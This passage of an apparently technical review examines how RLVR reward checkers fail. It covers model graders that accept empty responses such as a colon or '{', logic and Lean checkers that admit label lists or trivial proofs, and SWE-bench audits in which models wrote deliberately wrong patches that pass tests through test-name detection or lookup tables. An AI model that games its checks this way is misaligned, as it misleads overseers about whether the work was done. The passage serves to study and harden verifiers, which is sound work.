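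The type of answer matters even more. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on 2,000 responses that people had labelled right or wrong. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, gave the correct verdict on 83.6% of numerical answers, 72% of algebraic expressions, 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of free-text answers. Half of the responses were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored about 50%. The two lowest figures are far below that, so they must include something besides wrongful rejections, probably responses on which the program returned no verdict. Settings may matter too, since *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported an overall accuracy of 67% for Math-Verify on the same benchmark, while *VerifyBench* reported 45.9%.

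Xin measured the effect of settings directly. Xin took 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection is therefore an error, so nobody has to judge it. Xin scored each of the four configurations only on the kinds of rewriting it was claimed to handle, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

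Two of the configurations were settings of Math-Verify. One looked for plain expressions and accepted 53.8%. The default looked for LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting maths, and accepted 79.9%. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the full set of rewritten answers. A reviewer who read the library but not the line of training code that chose the setting could therefore predict the wrong verdict for about half of these answers.

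Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. For example, it accepted the LaTeX code for 1/2 but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. The configuration with the faulty tolerance accepted every equivalent answer it judged, but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. A policy would probably get no reward in either case, but a programmer would need to fix different things.

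Xin's figures don't show how many right answers lose their reward in training, because models don't write all these forms equally often. Gupta and Joshi address this by citing an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of those correct responses had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect checker rewards the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Suppose the policy solves such a problem correctly in seven of eight attempts and gives the key's wrong answer in the eighth. GRPO then assigns the wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each correct attempt an advantage of −0.38.

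Reading the checker can't reveal wrong answer keys, which are not rare. Gupta and Joshi describe a study whose researchers tried to create wrong keys from a model's wrong answers, but found that 16.4% of those answers were actually right, because either the original key was incomplete or the test for equivalence had failed. The researchers also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions paired with database queries.

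They also trained models on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A developer could easily mistake a loss of 1.5 points for ordinary variation, and so might not notice from benchmark results that one key in ten was wrong. Checking the keys again was the only remedy that worked.

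### Model graders that compare answers

To avoid wrongly rejecting answers, developers usually give a model grader the question, the key and the response, and ask whether the final answer matches the key. This handles many forms of answer that no programmer thought of. In Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict on 90.8% of the free-text answers. Its overall accuracy was 72.6% on a harder set, which they chose because other models disagreed about it.

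Huang and colleagues judged every response with a rule-based checker, then had a grader reconsider the ones the checker rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined reward averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained on the checker alone. Training with the combined reward took about a quarter longer.

A reviewer can still read the grader's prompt, but it is a poor guide to what the grader accepts. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and according to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of them became "Thought Process:". The grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had been accepting such opening phrases as correct answers.

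Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders on ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The questions came from five datasets, on subjects from school maths to general knowledge.

| Grader | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
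| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The prompt required a NO whenever a response was unclear or incomplete, and a colon is an incomplete answer to a maths problem. A reviewer who read the prompt would have correctly judged this rule sensible, but the models did not follow it.

Other details of the set-up had effects that are hard to guess from the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the key and the response, the average share of responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted on a set of school-maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a grader that sees the question solves it and then compares its own answer with the key. On one set of general reasoning questions, though, the share fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many such questions cannot be graded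 from the key and response alone.

Asking a model to explain its verdicts gives a reviewer more to read, but it could also lead to far more errors. A smaller Qwen model accepted 12.8% of the empty responses on the school-maths problems when it gave only a verdict. It accepted 87.6% when it reasoned before each verdict and Zhao and colleagues took the majority of five attempts.

Targeted training helped a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 labelled verdicts from earlier work, plus 20,000 opening sentences from model responses, which they labelled as wrong. The grader accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and still agreed closely with human judges. They did not use it to train a policy, so it is unknown whether a policy that keeps trying new responses could find some that the grader wrongly accepts.

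### Accuracy and resistance to gaming

Huang and colleagues found that a more accurate grader can be easier to game. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model for grading raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted. But when they used the fine-tuned grader in training, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

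The rule-based checker did not prevent this. It correctly rejected "{", but every answer it rejected went on to the grader. When either part can award the reward, the combined system has the false positives of both.

The original grader, before fine-tuning, also had this weakness. It accepted empty symbols such as "{" in 23.6% of tests, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the exploit, so a stronger policy might have collapsed with the same grader.

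The grader xVerify resisted these tricks much better. It is discriminative, meaning that it outputs only a verdict, while most of the graders in the study were generative. On the main types of attack, its larger version accepted at most 1.1% of wrong answers, compared with up to 35% for the fine-tuned generative grader. In a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's judgments. That run alone is limited evidence, since the original generative grader also held up in one, but it is consistent with the attack results.

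Huang and colleagues suggest that the discriminative grader held up best in their tests because it writes no intermediate text for a misleading response to steer, and because its training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones. The lack of intermediate text can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose graders also had to reply with only YES or NO, and most still accepted empty responses. A small Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the 160,000 labelled verdicts accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses, even without the added opening sentences. Training on clear verdicts therefore seems to matter more than avoiding intermediate text. This is inconvenient for reviewers, because the grader that did best in Huang and colleagues' tests gives no explanation for them to read.

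### Combining a checker with a learned score

A learned score can also add detail to a checker's verdict without being able to overturn it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called HERO. The researchers first tested both kinds of reward on 750 responses to maths problems whose answers are hard to compare. The best checker accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A learned reward model with a low acceptance threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

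HERO divides the rollouts for a prompt into those that the checker accepted and those that it rejected. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

- −α + 2αs for a rejected response
- (1 − β) + 2βs for an accepted response

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the checker accepts two responses with reward-model scores of 2 and 6, and rejects three with scores of −1, 3 and 7. The accepted ones get 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones get −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The response with a score of 7 gets far less than either accepted response, even though the reward model rated it highest. HERO then multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same weight, which is larger when the reward model's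 scores vary more.

A reviewer can establish from the formula that no rejected response will earn more than an accepted one for the same prompt, as long as α and β add up to less than 1. This guarantee does not apply to prompts where the checker rejects every response. On those prompts, a checker by itself gives no training signal, but under HERO the reward model alone determines which responses training reinforces. The narrow range of rewards does not limit the reward model's influence if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the original GRPO does.

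Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers.

| Reward used in training | Average on tests with easily checked answers | Average on tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Much of the gain came from ranking the rejected responses, perhaps because some of them were right, or nearly right, and the checker had failed to recognise them. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, HERO's lead over the checker on the second group of tests shrank to about two points. GPT-4o graded those tests by comparing answers with keys, so the last column depends on a method that has the weaknesses Zhao and colleagues found.

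### A logic checker that tested only the labels

So far, the faults of rule-based checkers have mostly denied the policy reward it deserved. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker that gave undeserved reward. In each task, the policy sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a logical rule that explains the difference. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

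The checker applies the answer to the trains and tests whether each one gets the right label. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference rule, because two correct rules can look different. But an answer that only lists the labels, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", also passes without giving a rule that explains them, much as a lookup table can pass the tests for a Fibonacci function.

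Helff and colleagues detected such answers by renaming the trains and cars and running the checker again. A rule about red cars still works when train0 becomes t1, but a list that mentions train0 does not. They ran this test on 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the 250 hardest, 184 of GPT-5 nano's answers passed only with the original names, compared with 59 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort and one from GPT-5. Some of these answers were lists disguised as rules, such as one that classed a train as eastbound if it had car0_1 or any of the other cars it named.

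GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models never did this. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, though they had to presume which OpenAI models had received it. Two open models allow a cleaner comparison. OLMo-3 32B gave no such answers, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training set-up but longer RLVR training, gave 13.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects first. In the run trained with the original checker, the rewards under the two checkers rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, the original checker was giving about 3.5 points more than the other, out of a maximum of 10. In the run trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

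The original checker had no bug in the ordinary sense, but a careful reader could have noticed that it never examines the form of the answer, and realised that a list of the eastbound trains would pass. The repair was also easy to state and review, which is an advantage over retraining a network. However, an answer that described each eastbound train by the exact colours and sizes of its cars would still pass after renaming, and would explain nothing.

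### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. To use Lean as a reward, a developer gives the policy a formal statement and rewards any proof that the kernel accepts. Two very different proofs can both pass, which largely avoids the trouble that answer checkers have with equivalent answers. The same kernel checks the proofs for every problem, so experts can review it once and rely on it for millions of tasks.

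The kernel can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined how often the meanings differ in five widely used collections of formal problems. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor, and ran them on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong.

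Dividing these totals by 10,000 does not give an error rate, because most findings are warnings that a person would have to assess, and several versions contain the same problems. Half of the certified defects (199) were uses of axioms in one collection, ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if a problem file declares its own theorem as an axiom, a policy can "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom.

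Other defects come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician but have a different formal meaning. A problem in another collection, CombiBench, assumed that a certain number was the smallest period of a sequence, but the formal definition counted a trivial case as a smaller period. The assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof with no relevant mathematics would pass.

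Sometimes the problem was wrong before anyone translated it. One ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1, y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which this solution satisfies with n = 1.

Such defects can lower or raise a prover's success rate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. In another collection, people had corrected some weakened statements, which made them harder, and the provers' success rates fell. In training, an impossible statement wastes computing, because every attempt fails and the policy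 learns nothing under GRPO. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because it rewards the policy for avoiding the mathematics it was meant to learn.

Even the first guarantee, that the kernel has checked the proof, depends on the software around the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in a Lean command called "apply?" could make a proof appear to succeed without ordinary kernel checking. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", runs compiled code and accepts the result, so a reviewer has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. The Lean community has since released a tool called comparator, which permits only a short list of axioms and forbids "native_decide". Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making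 the checks in a training reward as strict as possible.

Stricter software can't determine whether a formal statement is faithful to the original problem, so a person or another model has to compare the two. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. Experts also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a theorem about vector spaces as defective because it omits the textbook's condition of finite dimension, which they call necessary. The formal version does differ from the textbook's, but the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions if we assume the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does.

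Occasionally, an unexpectedly easy proof is the first sign that a problem was translated incorrectly into formal language. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

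## Unit tests as rewards

A unit test runs code on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a test suite covers only a sample of cases, whereas a Lean proof has to hold in every case its formal statement covers. Developers still use tests to reward programming because a test suite can accept many different correct programs and nobody has to write a proof.

### A repair task, step by step

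Many coding tasks come from repairs to open-source software. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, pairs reports of problems in 12 Python projects with the changes that resolved them. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers use it mainly to compare models, but many training sets have the same format.

One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. In *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects*, Hunwicks reported that Django mishandled binary data from a PostgreSQL database. The database returned the data as a "memoryview", a Python object that gives access to bytes in memory. Instead of sending the object's contents, which were "My Content" in the report's example, Django sent a description of the object, "<memory at 0x7fcc47ab2648>".

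The task then runs as follows:

1. A container, which is an isolated software environment, holds Django's code as it stood before the repair.
2. The policy reads the report, explores the code and edits it. It does not see the tests that will decide its reward.
3. The checker takes these edits, called a patch, and adds the tests that Django's developers wrote for their own repair.
4. The checker runs two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code, and a failure now would mean that the patch had broken something else.
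5. The policy gets a reward of 1 if every test on both lists passes, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call the developers' own repair the gold patch. In Django's *Fixed #30294 -- Allowed HttpResponse to accept memoryview content*, it changes one line of code, so that the step that already handled ordinary bytes also handles memoryviews. The repair came with one new test:

```
r = HttpResponse(memoryview(b'memoryview'))
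self.assertEqual(r.content, b'memoryview')
```

The test puts the word "memoryview" into a memoryview and checks that the same word comes back. Anyone who programs can read it but can easily overlook how little it requires. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model for patches that would pass this task's tests without solving the problem, and three of its patches passed the tests.

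| Patch | The test's input, "memoryview" | The report's example, "My Content" | Bytes that are not valid text, such as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch: convert to bytes | Right | Right | Right |
| Convert to bytes with a different command | Right | Right | Right |
| Decode as text, then encode again | Right | Right | Error |
| Always return "memoryview" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

All four patches earn a reward of 1. A second test with "My Content" would catch the last patch but not the third, and a test with image data would catch both. Some wrong program would still pass, such as a lookup table with an entry for each tested input. More tests help because each one makes the table longer, while the real repair stays at one line.

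### What a test suite leaves unchecked

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if its tests accept all solutions that follow the instructions and reject all others. Few test suites can meet that standard, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, use sets to explain why:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

B(T) is the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the task requires, and B(G) is everything the gold patch does, including incidental choices that the task leaves open. A passing patch is certain to be right only within B(T), so any faults lie in the part of B(P) outside B(T). In the Django task, the tests check one memoryview, but the task requires correct behaviour for all of them.

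Yao and colleagues checked whether patches that passed the official tests also met the task's requirements. For each patch, one model listed the requirements and wrote tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the gold patch passed it, the suspect patch failed it, and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed such a test. In one task, compressed data had to be smaller than the original, and the official test compared only the lengths. The patch passed by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data, which made it impossible to decompress.

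A reader could see from that test that nothing decompresses the data. But real suites have many tests, and a reader has to work out which ones are missing.

### Running wrong patches beside the gold patch

Rajan's audit, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks accept a wrong patch. It covered 49 tasks, the first 50 in the dataset minus one whose gold patch did not pass. The attacker, a language model, could read the issue, the first 30 lines of the gold patch and the fail-to-pass tests. It proposed up to three patches per task, intended to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches in which the model expressed high confidence.

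A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch, starting with the text of the changed lines. If the text differed, another model wrote a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which inputs the issue mentions. Rajan ran the probe twice with the gold patch, discarded any input whose result varied, and then ran it once with the suspect patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed its tests but gave different results from the gold patch.

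Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks. On three of these, its only passing patches copied the gold patch exactly or with a trivial edit, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Rajan then gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, in three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different results | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
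|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a reviewer who reports how hackable a suite is also has to say who attacked it. The attacker in the last row is closest to the position of a policy, which does not see the gold patch, though this attacker could still read the tests. In that row, 31% of the passing patches were the gold patch, so an auditor who counted every passing patch as a hack would have overcounted.

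Some of the wrong patches are blatant. One checked which functions were running and changed the program's behaviour only inside two named tests. Another set a database's security options only if the certificate file had the name used in the test. Other patches are debatable. In one task, the issue mentioned the empty list, and the suspect patch handled only that case, while the gold patch handled any empty collection. When Rajan counted only patches that a reader labelled as hacks, Sonnet 4's rate fell from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that behaved differently, so its 57.8% rate probably includes some acceptable alternatives.

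The stricter column can also omit real faults. The probe for the Django task did not mark non-text data as an input from the issue, even though binary data prompted Hunwicks's report. Rajan's sample came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

Models pass tasks with weak, hackable tests more often, but most of the gap reflects which tasks a model can pass at all. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 of the benchmark's tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those 28 tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. All 28 were among the 32 tasks for which Sonnet 5.5 could write any passing patch, and those 32 showed almost the same gap, 27.1 points. With the three runs pooled, hackability had a modest additional effect (p = 0.014).

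### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan asked a model to cheat in that experiment. Two public collections of training data show what passes tests when coding agents work on ordinary tasks. One comes from SWE-smith, a set of coding tasks. A model called SWE-agent-LM-32B was fine-tuned on 5,016 rollouts, all with patches that had passed the tests. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests acted as a reward because they determined which rollouts it imitated. The other collection, from R2E-Gym, is similar.

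Rajan set aside patches identical to the gold patch and probed one rollout per task from a selection of projects.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a conclusive probe | 873 | 485 |
| Different results on any input | 60.7% | about 76% |
| Different results on an input from the issue | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 6.9% | 5.4% |

The last row depends on a model's judgment. For each case in the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 read the issue, both patches and the probe results, and decided whether the difference was a fault. It could dismiss a difference but not add one. Of SWE-smith's 169 cases, it called 60 wrong, 91 harmless (such as a different order or format) and 18 unclear.

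A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 fixes wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must call a fix wrong, and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled the cases, and both reviewers are from the same model family as the model that wrote the probes, so they may share blind spots. The totals also leave out patches identical to the gold patch, so the rates would be slightly lower as shares of all rewarded patches.

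Some of the wrong fixes were tailored to the tests. One patch skipped the data path the test checked. Another recognised the random numbers the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table, which suggests the agent could see the test. Others look careless or incomplete, such as a login service that no longer required an encrypted connection, or a registry that loaded only 400 of 589 components. In R2E-Gym, one patch sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website when the user had chosen a setting meant to prevent that.

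In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch was better than the gold patch because it followed the issue more closely. SWE-smith's tasks start from a deliberately inserted bug. A language model writes the issue, and the gold patch simply removes the bug.

In a later sample of 384 rewarded rollouts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces collection, Rajan confirmed nine wrong fixes (2.3%). Two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that the original developers had included in the same change. On those tasks, a patch could earn the full reward without addressing the issue.

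### Model-written repairs

A hackable task needs a better test, and a language model can write one in seconds. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 tasks that an automatic score had selected for repair, eight of which were actually hackable. A useful test must pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan ran 111 of the new tests on the gold patch, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed.

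A suite with such a test would reject the correct repair, so the attempt to remove a false positive would have created a false negative. The faults were ordinary mistakes. One test imported a module under the wrong name, and another required the function "escape" to turn HTML codes into characters, when it does the reverse.

Rajan also had a model judge read each test and decide whether it would block the wrong patch. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge answered yes 92 times, and running the code settled 61 of these cases. The judge was right in 31. Another 14 tests failed on the gold patch, and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one. Even among tests that had first passed on the gold patch, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the version without that check, the judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed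 one.

Rajan's June version relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 tasks repaired. It gave a hackability rate of 28.6% because it counted the three tasks on which the attacker had only reproduced the gold patch. The later checks also exposed two faults in the audit's code, neither of which caused an error message. Some repair runs had loaded the wrong patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, and one script skipped any part of a patch that did not fit.

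Model-written tests were much more useful once Rajan accepted only those that passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong one. By November, 290 of 324 wrong fixes confirmed in SWE-smith's data had such a test. To find out whether a test blocks a given patch, a reviewer should therefore run it, because both people and models can explain code fluently and still be wrong about what it does. Running code doesn't prove it correct, though. A probe with 12 inputs is itself a small test suite, and two patches that agree on all 12 may differ on another input.

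Execution also cannot determine whether a difference matters. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan probed 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, and 542 (40%) gave different results on a requirement stated in the task. After three rounds of model review, Rajan counted only 12 (0.9% of all the patches) as confirmed wrong. Yao and colleagues had rejected 43.5% of passing patches on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and patches, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. Still, both found differences in around two patches in five, so most of the disagreement is probably about which differences count as faults. Someone has to decide that by reading, because it depends on what the task's author wanted.

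### Tests that reject correct solutions

Yao and colleagues assume in their diagram that tests check only what the task requires. OpenAI's audits show how often real tests check for more than that. The original developers usually wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, even though engineers had already screened the benchmark.

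- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution need not share. For example, one issue asked the Python tool Pylint to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a solution that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not describe. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate problems with a function. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
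- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose may contain more.

If a test requires the name "get_annotation" but the task doesn't specify it, and only one rollout in a group uses that name, GRPO strongly reinforces that rollout over equally good repairs. The policy then learns to guess or remember what the original developers did. OpenAI found signs of this in evaluation, where models that had seen a task during training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

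In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review.

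Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In one task, the instructions told the policy to use the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The task needed only one more sentence in its instructions. In another, the tests covered only how a new cache handled failures, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. Dan and colleagues discarded that task because their engineers did not write new tests.

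They found 141 tasks whose main fault was a requirement missing from the instructions, and only 34 whose main fault was insufficient tests. These counts don't establish that tests reject good solutions more often than they accept bad ones, because part of the audit, like OpenAI's first one, started from failed attempts, which reveal tests that are too strict. Rajan instead looked for tests that are too weak by starting from patches that pass. Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of the 100 tasks it tried from the repaired benchmark's 642. One of its patches replaced a program for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

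### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured what happens to a model trained on weak tests, which none of these audits did. It used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a separate project that had generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the extra ones. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the study, fixing the main measurements and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

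The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 exercises that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained with the extra tests led by only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. Both copies had improved on the starting model by between 1.6 and 2.9 points, so the gap was not small simply because neither had learned anything.

The higher reward came from programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or an input the exercise did not allow. The larger suite therefore had its own false negatives, and a reviewer who accepted all its results would have counted roughly twice as many wrong programs as there were.

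A check that needed little compute predicted, before training, which exercises would give undeserved reward. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On exercises the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. A reviewer could not have made this prediction by reading the tests, because it depends on which mistakes the model tends to make.

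The policy did not appear to learn to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In about 12% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced wrong code. But the wrong programs contained no trick that would work across exercises. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from each other.

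In the study by Helff and colleagues, listing the labels passed the logic checker on every task, and the policy did this increasingly often. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

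Zhang's result therefore shows that a model's reward on its training tasks can greatly overstate its ability, and that weak tests do not always do measurable harm. It does not show that weak tests are safe, because the models were tiny by current standards and the exercises were short. Two other models of similar size gave broadly similar results, and runs of 800 steps showed no growth in false positives, though for one of those models the check was not sensitive enough to rule out a modest increase. An average can also hide damage to particular tasks. On unseen exercises with leaky tests, the copy trained with the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher, but the difference was reversed in one of the other models.

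Results from repository tasks are less reassuring. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on such tasks with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. In its controlled comparisons, strengthening the tests improved results on tasks outside the training set but made the models look worse on the training tasks. The smaller model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on the original R2E-Gym data, and 65.0% when trained on filtered tasks from three collections with stronger tests. That gain combines the effects of better tests and better task selection.

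## The environment around the reward code

Stronger tests reject more wrong patches, but no fair test can reject a copy of the gold patch, the developers' own repair. Suppose the policy in the Django task found it somewhere in its container and pasted it in. Every test would pass, and a reward of 1 would be correct for the patch. But training would reinforce searching for an existing answer, when the designer wanted the policy to learn to repair code.

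Every line of the checker in this example is correct. The reward goes wrong because it depends on the whole environment, which is everything that makes up a task, including the prompt, files, version history, tools, network access, feedback and the checker itself. The reward also depends on the mix of expected answers. If nearly every expected answer in a test suite is "no", a program that can only answer "no" gets a high reward.

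### Faults in 147 environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company General Reasoning found when it audited its training environments. The company used 147 environments, ranging from software and science to finance and games, to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. It audited the environments before and throughout training, and made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories.

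| Fault | Environments with a fix |
|---|---|
| Reference answers, rubrics or hidden test names in feedback, metadata or error messages | 60 |
| Solutions the policy could recover from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| "From scratch" programs that passed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Lookup tables of expected outputs | 2 |
| Constant answers that earned much of the score | 16 |
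| Badly designed rewards, such as more reward for more tool calls | 11 |
| Crashes, stalls and limits that ended sessions | 49 |
| Failures of model graders | 11 |
| Wrong grading and broken tasks | 34 |
| Badly ordered task lists and empty prompts | 3 |
| Episodes that ended on input the environment had not graded | 24 |
| Repeat submissions that the environment graded again | 48 |
| Agents interfering with each other's files or grading | 24 |
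| Honest work blocked, or results hidden | 23 |

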